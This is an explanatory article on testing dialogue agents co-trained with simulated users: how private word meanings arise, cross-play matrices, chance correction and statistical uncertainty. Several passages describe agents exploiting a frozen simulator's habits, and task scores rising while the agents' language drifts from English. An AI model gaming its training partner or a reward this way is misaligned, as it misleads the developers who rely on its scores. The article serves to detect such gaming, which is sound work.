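# Testing co-trained dialogue agents with human partners and held-out simulators

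## How agents trained together come to use words in their own way

A dialogue agent is a computer program that holds a conversation to get something done, such as booking a table, selling a car or agreeing how to split some goods. Developers usually build one in two stages. First, a neural network learns fluent language by imitating a large body of human text. Then reinforcement learning trains it to succeed at the task. In this second stage, the network holds a conversation and receives a score at the end (1 for a correct booking, say, and 0 for a wrong one), but it is never shown the right thing to say. The training procedure then makes the words the network used slightly more likely in future if the score was good, and slightly less likely if it was bad.

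This training takes thousands of conversations, more than most developers can afford to hold with people, so a second model, called a simulated user or user simulator, plays the customer. It starts each conversation with a hidden goal ("a table for four on Friday, on the terrace") and replies as a customer with that goal might. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) said this was already the standard way to train goal-oriented agents.

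The developer then has to decide whether the simulator may change while the agent learns. *MIMESIS* (2026), a method for building user simulators, trains the simulator on human conversations first, then keeps its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) frozen while the agent trains. The alternative is co-training, which updates the agent and its simulated partner in the same training process, so that each adapts to the other. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a health coach this way. After each batch of practice interviews, both the coach and the simulated client change, and the next batch pairs the new versions.

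### How a phrase acquires a private meaning

In an invented example of how training agents together can go wrong, a restaurant's booking agent has learned its English from transcripts of a human clerk. The clerk never asked callers whether they wanted to sit inside or on the terrace, but greeted regulars with "The usual table?" A simulated customer has a goal that is hidden from the agent and includes a seating preference, which is the terrace half of the time. The simulated customer answers only what the agent asks. Both the agent and the simulated customer score 1 if the booking matches the goal and 0 otherwise.

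At first the agent has no way to find out about seating, so it guesses, and half its bookings are right. Then, in one conversation, it happens to produce "The usual table?" The simulator has no usual table and answers "Yes" more or less at random. The agent books the terrace, also more or less at random, and this turns out to match the hidden goal. The pair scores 1, compared with a running average of 0.5.

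The training procedure cannot tell luck from skill. It nudges the agent towards asking that question again and towards booking the terrace when the answer is "Yes". It also nudges the simulator towards answering "Yes" when its goal is the terrace. Each nudge is tiny, but each makes the other more profitable. Let *p* be the probability that the simulator says "Yes" when its goal is the terrace, and *q* the probability that it says "Yes" when its goal is a table inside. Let *a* be the probability that the agent books the terrace after a "Yes", and *b* the probability that it does so after a "No". If everything else in the booking is right, the share of correct bookings is

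½ + ½ (*p* − *q*)(*a* − *b*).

Before the lucky conversation, both differences are zero and the score is 50%. Afterwards, both are slightly above zero, and increasing either one raises the payoff from increasing the other. The score is 52% when both differences are 0.2, about 90% when both are 0.9, and 100% when both are 1. By then, "The usual table?" means "Would you like to sit on the terrace?", which no customer would guess. A first-time caller who says "Yes" out of politeness gets the terrace, whether or not they wanted it. For callers who always say "Yes", *p* equals *q* and the score falls back to 50%.

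The formula gives the same result when both differences are negative. If the first lucky booking had been for a table inside, "Yes" would have come to mean "inside", with the same perfect score. The convention therefore depends on chance events in the training run, and an agent paired with a simulator from a run that settled on the opposite meaning would get every table wrong. The agent settled on the odd phrase because it came up first, not because it worked better. A plain question about seating would have worked as soon as the agent tried it.

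If the simulator is frozen, *p* stays equal to *q*, the product stays at zero, and the agent gains nothing by asking about the usual table. The phrase can acquire a private meaning only if both the agent and the simulator change during training. Partner-specific language is wording like this, whose intended meaning the training partner recovers and a competent newcomer does not.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

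Researchers use the term "language drift" for the general movement away from human usage. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) introduced the usual division of drift into three kinds. Its experiments used a reference game, in which a speaker describes one of several items and a listener must pick it out. In this version, the speaker sees two pictures, one marked as the target, and writes a short description. The listener sees the same pictures without the mark and chooses one. A correct choice gives both players a reward, and a wrong one gives both the same penalty. Some speakers learned alongside a listener that was also learning, and others learned with a fixed one.

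Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. A booking agent that has drifted this way might write "table table Friday four terrace yes yes". Milder forms look like shorthand. Lu and colleagues give the example of "is it a cat?" shrinking to "is cat?"

In semantic drift, messages stop matching what they literally describe, as when a word takes on a new meaning. Whenever the booking agent writes "I have put you by the window", it books the terrace, so the sentence is grammatical but false. "The usual table?" is another example, since "usual" has come to mean "outdoor". One speaker in the picture game came to use "tree" to mean the ground, and produced "the tent is in the tree".

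In pragmatic drift, a message stays grammatical and true, but the training partner takes something from it that a human would not. Suppose the booking agent writes "Our kitchen closes at ten", which is true, but the simulator has learned to treat the sentence as news that the terrace is full and to ask for another day. A human caller would just note the closing time. Lazaridou and colleagues found a real case in which the speaker wrote "Mike has a hat" about a pair of pictures. The description was true of both, so a person could only pick at random, but the listener that had trained with the speaker picked correctly. The sentence had taken on an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow, or perhaps only that the target picture was darker.

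(Lu and colleagues list a different third kind, functional drift, in which an agent's words and its actions come apart, as when it agrees to one trade and carries out another.)

None of this shows in the in-pair score, which is the agent's task success with the partner it trained with. If an agent and a simulator that speak ordinary English both swapped the words "inside" and "terrace", in what they write and in how they read each other, every booking would come out the same and so would the score. The same holds for any other recoding, even into gibberish, provided that both sides share it. A high in-pair score is evidence that information got across, but it does not show which code the pair used. Lu and colleagues, whose seeded iterated learning is one of several methods for preventing drift, attribute the problem to the reward, because an agent that optimises only for completing the task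 has no incentive to keep the language it started with.

The score can even rise as the agents' English gets worse, because a pair that no longer keeps to English has more signals to choose from. In the picture game, the speaker that had learned no English did best with its own listener, but people who read its messages did no better than chance. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes an older experiment by Bouchacourt and Baroni, in which two networks learned to signal to each other about photographs of some 500 kinds of object. When the experimenters replaced the photographs with blobs of random noise, the networks did nearly as well. Their symbols evidently had little to do with objects such as dogs or cars, and the networks were probably comparing superficial features of the two images. Lazaridou and Baroni complain that the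 great majority of studies in their field test agents only with the partners they trained with. Such tests cannot distinguish a general skill at communicating from adaptation to one partner.

### Deal or No Deal

The best-known case of drift comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), in which Facebook's AI research laboratory built agents that bargain in English. Later work on co-training has reused its game. Two players must divide a pool of five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) that both can see. Each player has private values for the objects, which add up to 10 points over the whole pool. Every object is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. The players exchange free-form messages until one marks the deal as done, and then each separately records who gets what. Both score zero if their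 records conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

Facebook's announcement of the work used a pool of two books, one hat and three balls, with each ball worth 3 points to the first player. To complete the example, suppose the hat is worth 1 point to that player and the books nothing, while the second player values each book at 4 points, the hat at 2 and the balls at nothing. The first player should clearly get the balls and the second the books, so they only need to bargain over the hat. If the first player gets it, they score 10 and 8 points respectively, and otherwise they score 9 and 10.

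The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, and then practised by reinforcement learning. After each practice negotiation, the procedure subtracted the running average of earlier scores from the agent's score and changed the probability of every word the agent had written in proportion to the difference, with larger changes for later words. This difference did not measure how closely the agent's language resembled English. Lewis and colleagues report that training both negotiators in this way "led to divergence from human language". They therefore kept the second negotiator fixed, and gave the learning agent one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates.

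Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reprints a sample of the diverged dialogue from *The Atlantic*. One agent repeats variations on "i can i i everything else", and the other answers "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" to the end of the line. A spokesperson for the laboratory told the magazine that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested that in such a code, saying "the" five times could mean wanting five copies of an item.

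By July 2017, a story was circulating that researchers had shut the project down in alarm. Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and no shutdown. The team wanted bots that could talk with people, so it stopped the experiments in which the bots used words in ways people don't, and changed the training. The episode is weak evidence because the paper gives no figure for the divergence, and the famous transcript shows structural drift, which readers can spot without a test.

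### Why simulators are moving again

The 2017 agents were small networks that learned from a few thousand dialogues, while today's are large language models with a much better command of English. The problem has still come back, because freezing the partner, though a workable fix, has a drawback of its own.

An agent can learn to exploit a frozen simulator's fixed habits. Lewis and colleagues saw this in earlier work, where their agents kept rephrasing the same demand, which worked better on the frozen negotiator than on people. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, find the same problem in language-model agents. A language model playing the user tends to behave in a narrow range of ways, so the agent learns strategies that suit that range but transfer poorly to other simulators and to real users. One of their remedies is to co-train the agent with a population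 of simulators that also learn. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, identify a similar problem and train both roles together, in the bargaining game and in a telesales task where the agent tries to get a customer's permission for a follow-up contact. *Self-Distilled Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) likewise trains a recommender and its simulated user together.

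In the loosest form of co-training, the simulated user is not trained by reinforcement learning. In *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent in charge of the training run reads the logs and edits the simulated user while the dialogue agent is learning. It changes explicit rules about what the user reveals and when, or rewrites the persona in the user's prompt. The dialogue agent then adapts to the edited user, and its new behaviour prompts further edits. In one case, the coding agent made the simulated user volunteer information more often. One measure of success rose, but the share of turns in which the dialogue agent asked a question fell from 40% to 26%. The coding agent reversed the change because the more forthcoming user was hiding this decline. No word had changed its meaning, but the same problem arose, because the score had improved through the user adapting to the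 agent.

It is much less certain than the 2017 story suggests that these systems develop partner-specific language. Wang and colleagues penalise each model for straying from its starting point, and they sometimes pair it with older versions of its partner, which would not have learned a newly formed code. They report that co-training improved results with unfamiliar partners. Yu and colleagues report the same, and found a similar gain with real users. The simulated user's reward also matters. In the booking example, both models benefit from a private code. The simulated client of Long and colleagues learns to prefer replies that make the coach do worse, which gives it little incentive to develop a shared code, and the telesales customer is rewarded for behaving realistically. In the bargaining game, a private word for "three balls" that helps the players reach an agreement benefits both,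 even when they are scored separately, because neither gets anything without an agreement.

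## Designing the comparison: who is paired with whom, and what counts as a drop

A tester cannot detect a private code from the in-pair score, so the tester has to split the pair up and have the agent do the same tasks with a different partner. The drop is the in-pair score minus the score with the new partner. The new partner differs from the old one in many ways besides its language, and most of the design work goes into keeping those other differences from affecting the result.

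The first step is to freeze the agent. Its parameters, instructions and sampling settings must stay the same with every partner, because an agent that kept learning could pick up a new partner's habits during the test. The tester should also choose which saved version of the agent to use before seeing any scores with new partners. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the sampling temperature to make results vary less, because this changes the behaviour under test. Temperature controls how often a language model picks something other than its most likely next word. In one of Miller's hypothetical examples, lowering it to zero raises a model's accuracy on true-or-false questions from 67% to 75%.

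The second step is to fix the tasks. Every partner gets the same list of hidden goals, none of which appeared in training, and the same rule decides what counts as success. In the bargaining tests of *IB-RL*, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 scenarios that were absent from training and averaged the results over both seats in the negotiation. The success rule also has to cover awkward cases, such as malformed messages. In these tests, a model that produced one got two more attempts, and the negotiation counted as a failure if both were also malformed. The same rule applied to every method.

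### Choosing the partners

Pairing the agent with its training partner gives the in-pair score and takes no extra work. Every other partner differs from the training partner in some way, and a lower score is informative only if the tester knows what the difference is.

The smallest change of partner is to pair the agent with the original simulator, a copy saved before co-training began. It has the same network design and instructions as the trained simulator and lacks only what that simulator learned alongside the agent. If the agent does worse with the copy, the cause lies somewhere in that shared training. The test takes little compute, and a developer can repeat it at intervals during training. Wang and colleagues did something similar with their telesales agent, whose success with a fixed simulator rose early on and then declined. The test's weakness is that the agent practised with the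 original simulator, or something very close to it, at the start of training.

A partner from another training run was trained by the same procedure but with a different random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a run. If the agent fails with such a partner, the two runs probably settled on different conventions. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes this test as standard practice in research on zero-shot coordination, which tries to build agents that can cooperate with partners they have never encountered. Each new partner requires a complete training run. That took Wolski and colleagues up to nine hours on one graphics processor for a small network learning a cooperative game, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their language models on 32 processors. The test can also miss a private code, because both runs may settle on the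 same one. In the booking example, about half of all runs would settle on "Yes" meaning the terrace. An agent from one of those runs would pass the test with a simulator from another and still confuse human callers.

A held-out simulator is a simulated user that took no part in the agent's training, usually a different language model with its own instructions. It is the cheapest stand-in for a new partner. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) paid between $0.006 and $0.18 per conversation for the seven simulated users they compared, so simulating the user in 400 conversations would cost between about $2.50 and $74. A model from a different family than the agent's is safer, since language models can favour output from similar models when they evaluate it. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated users gave one selected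 agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of the three sets of quality checks studied detected the favouritism.

Only people can show directly whether people understand the agent, but they are also the most expensive partners. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) lists the work involved: preparing realistic tasks, instructing and paying participants, and handling the variation in their behaviour, especially when they come from crowdsourcing platforms. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rates human partners as costly and not reproducible, but new to the agent and diverse. It rates partners from ordinary training runs the opposite on all four points. A cheap simulator can't simply replace people, though. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31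 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent throughout, and concluded that success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator.

### Filling in the cross-play matrix

Testing an agent with a partner it did not train with is called cross-play. A cross-play matrix shows the score of each pairing, with a row for each agent and a column for each partner. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) write the entry in row *i* and column *j* as *J*(π*ᵢ*, π*ⱼ*), where π*ᵢ* and π*ⱼ* are the players' policies (their rules for choosing what to do) and *J* is their average score together.

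If the rows and columns list the same training runs in the same order, the in-pair scores lie on the diagonal. With *S* runs, there are *S* in-pair scores and *S*(*S* − 1) cross-play scores. Wolski and colleagues average each group and subtract the cross-play average from the in-pair average. Suppose that three runs of the booking example have developed fully private codes. "Yes" has come to mean the terrace in runs A and B, and inside in run C.

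| | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent C | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The in-pair average is 100% and the cross-play average is 33%, a drop of 67 points, but no single pairing scores close to 33%. Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several separate values, which is a good reason to publish the whole matrix along with the average.

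In a booking task, agent A with simulator C and agent C with simulator A are different pairings, and their scores can differ. In a bargaining game, one policy can take either seat, so it can also play against a copy of itself. As a result, authors use "self-play" in two senses. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) use it for agents that play with the partners they trained with, so a self-play score is an in-pair score. Wolski and colleagues do the same, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) similarly pairs an agent with partners from the same random seed. Sriraman and colleagues use it for a policy that plays with itself.

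"Self-play" can mean pairing an agent with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained with. The two are the same if a single policy learned by playing both roles, but they differ in *IB-RL*, which trained two separate networks to bargain with each other. *IB-RL* uses "self-play" for a network paired with its own copy, which it never trained against, and "cross-play" for the pair that trained together. The trained pair reached a deal in 97.4% of negotiations and the copies in about 71%. A reader who took "self-play" to mean the trained pair would wrongly conclude that the networks reached more deals with unfamiliar partners.

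### Allowing for easy and difficult partners

Some simulated users are easier to serve than others, whatever language the agent uses. Jain and Sandhu ran one frozen agent through 375 customer-service tasks with each of their seven simulated users, and its average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending only on the simulated user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a difference of nearly 9 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet playing the user. Neither study involved co-training, so a drop of 10 or 15 points can arise without any private language.

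A weak training partner causes the opposite error. One of the smaller bargaining agents of Wang and colleagues reached a deal in 51.7% of negotiations with its training partner and in 72.3% with a much stronger held-out model, so the drop was minus 20.6 points. The agent and its training partner may still have had a private code, since the stronger model's skill could have outweighed whatever it failed to understand. Some measures hide such cases. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides cross-play scores by in-pair scores and caps the result at 1. It also assigns a similarity of 1 to two pairs that always fail, because their results match. This may suit the paper's purpose of grouping similar agents, but it would be a poor way to look for private language.

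The remedy is to pair the same partners with a second agent that cannot have a private code. The obvious choice is the initial agent, saved before co-training. The following invented example still has one empty cell.

| | Trained simulator | Original simulator | Held-out simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 92% | 78% | 74% |
| Initial agent | | 70% | 66% |

The co-trained agent scores 92% with its co-trained simulator, 14 points more than with the original simulator and 18 more than with the held-out one. But the initial agent also scores 4 points lower with the held-out simulator than with the original, so 4 of the 18 points probably reflect a more difficult customer. Comparing gains is clearer. Co-training raised the pair's score by 22 points, from 70% to 92%. The agent gained 8 points with the original simulator (from 70% to 78%) and 8 with the held-out one (from 66% to 74%),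 so the other 14 points appear only when it is paired with its co-trained simulator.

Those 14 points could come from private language, or co-training could have made the simulator an easier customer, perhaps one that gives its whole goal away in the first message. We can tell which by filling the empty cell, which pairs the initial agent with the trained simulator. If the initial agent scores 84%, the trained simulator is 14 points easier for both agents, and the trained agent is 8 points better than the initial one with either simulator. If the initial agent scores 70%, the simulator has not become easier, and the 14 points appear only when the trained agent is paired with the trained simulator. All of the gain from "The usual table?" depends on that pairing, because the code doesn't help unless both sides have learned it.

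A gain that appears only when the two trained partners are paired may still come more from tactics than from language. For example, an agent might have learned that its training simulator gives in at the third request. The drop includes every kind of dependence on the partner, so finding out how much of it is linguistic requires examining the messages.

A new partner can also hide the problem by being too helpful. If a caller opens with "A table for four on the terrace, please", the agent has no reason to ask about the usual table, and the private meaning does no harm. Simulated users often volunteer information before the agent asks for it. This was the most common fault in Jain and Sandhu's tests, even though the instructions forbade it, and the agent's success rate hardly changed when it happened. A tester should therefore check that new partners wait for the agent's questions before drawing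 conclusions from a small drop.

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang and colleagues propose a method that requires more training to account for differences between partners. They train a specialist for each test partner and compare the agent's score with the specialist's, which estimates the best possible score with that partner. This standard may be too high for dialogue agents, because a specialist trained with one simulator can learn to exploit its quirks, and an agent that speaks plain English should not be penalized for failing to do so.

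### Correcting for chance

How bad a drop is also depends on how far the score could fall. Suppose that a listener in a reference game picks the right picture 90% of the time with its training partner and 60% of the time with a new one. The drop is 30 points. With two pictures to choose from, guessing alone would give 50%, so most of the communication has gone. With ten pictures, guessing would give 10%, and most of it has survived. The correction for chance is

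share lost = (in-pair score − score with new partner) ÷ (in-pair score − chance score).

The share lost is 30 ÷ 40 = 75% with two pictures and 30 ÷ 80 = 38% with ten. Hu and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers and win a point if they choose the same one. Players who trained together can always win, but with a stranger they can only guess, which works one time in ten. The raw drop is 90 percentage points, but the share lost is 100% because they do no better than chance with a stranger.

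The chance score is harder to work out in more complicated tasks. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) had a simulated aircraft tell a ground vehicle which of four sectors to drive to. They set the floor at 24.2%, the success rate of the best hand-written strategy that used no messages. Vehicles trained without messages scored zero, but Chauhan and Bera attributed this to the training rewards, which had led the vehicles to settle on a strategy that never reaches the goal. Success was 98.0% in their trained pairs and 14.4% with partners from other runs, so the share lost is 85% with a floor of zero and 113% with a floor of 24.2%. A value above 100% means that the pairs did worse with messages than the best strategy did without them, because the ground vehicle acted on the messages and went to the wrong place.

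The correction does not measure whether the new partner is more difficult, so it does not replace the comparison with the initial agent. It is also unreliable when the in-pair score is barely above chance. If the score is 52% with the training partner and 51% with the new partner, and chance is 50%, a drop of one percentage point makes the share lost 50%.

### The drop as a covariance

Wang and colleagues, in *IB-RL*, give the drop a formal definition under the name "static-counterpart mismatch". They had in mind agents that train with a frozen partner, but the definition works for any agent:

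mismatch = *J*(train) − *J*(deploy).

*J*(train) is the frozen agent's expected reward with its training partner, and *J*(deploy) is its expected reward averaged over the partners it meets after training. The mismatch between the two equals a covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together, and the derivation shows where a drop comes from.

Let *c* be a complete conversation, including the hidden goal, and *R*(*c*) its reward. Let *P*(*c*) be the probability of *c* when the agent talks to its training partner, and *Q*(*c*) its probability with the new partners. The in-pair score is the sum of *P*(*c*)*R*(*c*) over all possible conversations, and the new score is the sum of *Q*(*c*)*R*(*c*).

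Let *w*(*c*) = *Q*(*c*) ÷ *P*(*c*). This ratio is above 1 for conversations that are more likely with the new partners and below 1 for less likely ones. For any one new partner, the ratio depends only on the partners' replies, because the agent is frozen and responds to the same history in the same way, so the probabilities of its own words cancel. Since *Q* = *P* × *w*, the new score is the average of *w* × *R* over conversations with the training partner. The average of *w* over those conversations is the sum of all the *Q*(*c*), which is 1.

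The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The covariance of *R* and *w* is therefore the new score minus the in-pair score. The drop is the same thing with its sign reversed:

drop = Cov(*R*, 1 − *w*).

The drop is positive when the conversations that earn high rewards with the training partner tend to be less likely with new partners.

For example, suppose callers want the terrace and the agent asks, "The usual table?" The trained simulator answers "Yes" 90% of the time and gets the terrace; otherwise it answers "No" and gets a table inside. A new simulator gives each answer half the time. The ratio *w* is 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 for the successful conversation and 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 for the failed one. The average of *R* × (1 − *w*) is 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.4, and the average of 1 − *w* is zero, so the covariance is 0.4, which matches the fall in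 the score from 90% to 50%.

The formula depends on the partners' behaviour overlapping. Wang and colleagues assume that every new partner has some chance of giving any reply the training partner can give. This assumption fails if, for example, the trained simulator always answers "Yes" when it wants the terrace and a new caller always answers "What usual table?" The agent has never seen this reply, so it books at random and its score falls from 100% to 50%. The covariance is still zero, because every conversation with the trained simulator earns the same reward.

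The reply that has disappeared is one problem, and the reply that the new partner has added is another. The algebra requires that the *training* partner could have given every reply the new partner gives, which is the converse of the stated assumption. The trained simulator has zero probability of replying "What usual table?", so the conversation that contains it is missing from the average, and the average of *w* is no longer 1.

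Language models that sample their words normally give every reply at least a tiny probability, so the formula holds for them in principle. But a reply the training partner would produce once in a billion conversations will not appear in any practical sample. The covariance explains what a drop is, but a tester cannot estimate it reliably from records of the trained pair, so the agent has to talk to the new partners.

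### How many conversations, and how many training runs

A score from a limited number of conversations is an estimate. If *n* independent trials give a success rate *s*, Miller's formula for the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *s*. For 400 trials at 78% success, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 400) = 0.0207, or about 2.1 points, so the interval is 78% plus or minus about 4 points. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many trials.

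A drop is less certain than either score used to calculate it, because it includes the error in both. With 400 trials each, the drop from 92% to 78% is 14 points plus or minus 4.9. Comparing gains with the held-out simulator is fairer because it allows for the partner's difficulty, but it is less precise. It combines four scores (92%, 70%, 74% and 66%), so its result is 14 points plus or minus 8.2.

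Giving every partner the same tasks recovers some of the precision. Tasks that are hard with one partner tend to be hard with another, and subtracting the scores task by task cancels out that shared difficulty. In the simple drop from 92% to 78%, a correlation of 0.3 between the two sets of results would cut the margin of error from 4.9 points to about 4.1.

Repeating each task also helps, but it reduces only the noise that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this from the noise that comes from which questions the test includes. For a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of 11 points between two typical models, and that pairing the questions and averaging over repeats lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

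Repeats also make it easy to overstate the sample size. Suppose the 400 trials were 100 booking goals with four conversations each. If all four conversations for a goal always had the same result, there would be only 100 independent results, and the margin would be 8 points instead of 4. Real data fall in between. Miller gives a formula for such clustered results, and found that on one reading test the correct standard error was three times the naive one. As a simple alternative, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) repeatedly draws whole questions at random, with all their variants, and recalculates the result each time to see how much it varies. It also cites an estimate by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. In *IB-RL*, Wang and colleagues held three conversations with each of 500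 simulated customers and clustered the results by customer.

All these calculations concern one agent. A claim about a training *method*, such as "co-training with this reward leads to private codes", needs several training runs, with each run counted as one observation. In the booking example, chance early in training determines which code emerges, or whether the agent asks a plain question instead. Ten thousand conversations with one agent would measure that agent's behavior very precisely, but provide almost no evidence about what the next run would produce.

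The cross-play matrix can mislead because its scores are not independent. Eight runs produce 56 cross-play scores, and each run takes part in 14 of them. In one of the setups that Wolski and colleagues tested, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest, and those three affected 36 of the 56 scores.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that many earlier papers ignored the dependence between cross-play scores that share a run. The average of the scores is still a fair estimate, but the usual standard error is wrong. They propose using two fresh runs for every cross-play score, so that eight runs yield four independent scores. This is wasteful when each run takes a lot of compute. Chauhan and Bera kept all 600 cross-play scores from their 25 runs and calculated the uncertainty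 by repeatedly resampling whole runs.

In some runs, agents fail even with their own training partner, so their low cross-play scores reflect incompetence rather than a private code. Wolski and colleagues set a minimum in-pair score and discarded the 11 of their 22 setups that fell below it. This threshold should be fixed before any cross-play, and the results then apply only to runs that met it. A developer with only one co-training run can still measure that agent's drop, with an uncertainty interval based on variation across tasks, but has no basis for an interval on the drop in a new run of the same method.

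## Pairing agents from different training runs

A developer who has trained an agent and its simulator together can repeat the training with a different random seed, then pair each agent with the simulator from the other run. This takes computing time but no participants or new simulator, so for small networks it is the easiest behavioural test of partner-specific language to run. Hu and colleagues reason that if agents from two runs of one method can't work together, they are unlikely to work with agents built some other way, let alone with people.

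### Why two perfect pairs can fail together

Two runs of the booking example can settle on opposite meanings of "Yes", and the same can happen with made-up words. If "ka" means the terrace and "bo" means inside in one run, and the reverse in another, agents trained together get every booking right, but a speaker and a listener from different runs get every booking wrong.

With two words, two runs have an even chance of learning the same code. With *n* meanings and *n* words, the chance that two independent runs chose the same word for any one meaning is 1/*n*, so the average score across many swapped pairs is also 1/*n*, the same as guessing. A match is even less likely when there are more words than meanings. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) trained a speaker with 20 symbols, which sees which of three landmarks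 is the goal, and a listener that has to move there. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and speakers and listeners from separate runs failed to communicate.

### Trying to translate between runs

Chauhan and Bera trained aircraft and ground vehicles together in 25 runs. Swapping partners between runs cut success from 98.0% to 14.4%. At every step the aircraft sends one of four symbols whose meanings the agents invented during training, and the vehicle has no other way to learn which sector to head for. Since the aircraft contributes only these messages, the drop must come from differences between runs in what the symbols mean.

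If the runs had differed only in how they assigned the same four labels to the four sectors, the average score would be 25% by the 1/*n* rule. The actual score is well below that, which suggests that the codes differ in more than their labels.

Chauhan and Bera tested this by looking for a dictionary that translates between runs. In the "ka" and "bo" example, swapping the two words brings the mixed pair's score to 100%. For the aircraft and vehicles, the best single dictionary closed only 17% of the gap, raising success from 14.4% to about 29%. A deliberately scrambled dictionary, which should have had no effect, closed 9%, so some of that gain is an artefact. With 95% confidence, at least 77% of the gap remained whichever dictionary they used.

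They also tried a separate dictionary for each of four contexts, in case a symbol's meaning changed during an episode. This did slightly worse than using a single dictionary. Most episodes ended before reaching the later contexts, which left about nine steps of data for one context and two for another, so those dictionaries mostly fitted noise. The comparison was inconclusive with eight runs, but 25 runs showed that the extra dictionaries hurt performance.

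To help explain why translation fails, Chauhan and Bera trained a decoder to guess the goal's sector from the aircraft's symbol. On symbols from the same run, the decoder was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. On another run's symbols it was right 27.1% of the time, or 41.6% after relabelling, which is still no better than always guessing the most common sector. The symbols carried about as much information about which way to steer as about where the goal was. One run's symbol might therefore mean "north, and turn left" while another run divides the possibilities differently, in which case the symbols can't be translated one for one.

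### Pairing an agent with its own copy

If an agent has learned both sides of a conversation, a tester can let it talk to a copy of itself to look for a private code, without a second training run. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) gave one network a fruit and the other a choice of two tools. The networks exchanged single symbols from a vocabulary of ten until one of them picked a tool, and both scored if it was the better tool for that fruit. They changed roles from game to game, so each learned to describe both fruit and tools.

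Trained pairs picked the better tool about 97% of the time. An agent paired with its copy did so 67% of the time, and 65% with kinds of fruit that were absent from training. Some tools are good for most fruit, so the copies could beat chance (50%) even if none of the code survived. Pairs trained without communication reached 85% to 88%, well above the copies.

Bouchacourt and Baroni trained a classifier to identify the fruit and the tools from the messages, using games in which one particular network held the fruit. When the networks swapped roles, the classifier did no better than guessing from overall frequencies. Each network had its own vocabulary, which its partner had learned to understand. This can happen in bargaining, where both players do the same job. The copy test does not apply to a booking agent, because the agent can't take its customer's place.

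### What else can lower the score

Hu and colleagues tested agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or rank. With one standard training method, 12 agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they trained with, but 2.52 with agents from other runs. The hints had acquired private meanings during training. For example, one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

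Those 12 agents came from four network designs with three seeds each, so partners often differed in design as well as seed. The score of another model, which Hu and colleagues downloaded, fell only from 23.99 to 20.99 with partners that differed from it in seed alone. They had picked that model for its good cross-play score, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a change of network design can account for much of a drop in score.

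One unusual run can also dominate the average. A second group of 12 agents, which had an extra training task, averaged 24.09 with their training partners and 17.65 in cross-play with each other. Excluding the worst agent raises the cross-play average to 21.09, so that agent accounted for more than half of the drop. It took part in 22 of the 132 pairings, and the averages imply that it scored only about half a point with the others. The in-pair scores hardly varied, so its low cross-play scores came from strange habits rather than poor play.

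Lerer and Peysakhovich found a similar failure in a traffic game without messages. Ten agents crossed a grid, gaining 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent that moved into a group with the opposite habit did badly. A dialogue agent can depend on its partner's tactics in the same way, for example on which side makes the first offer.

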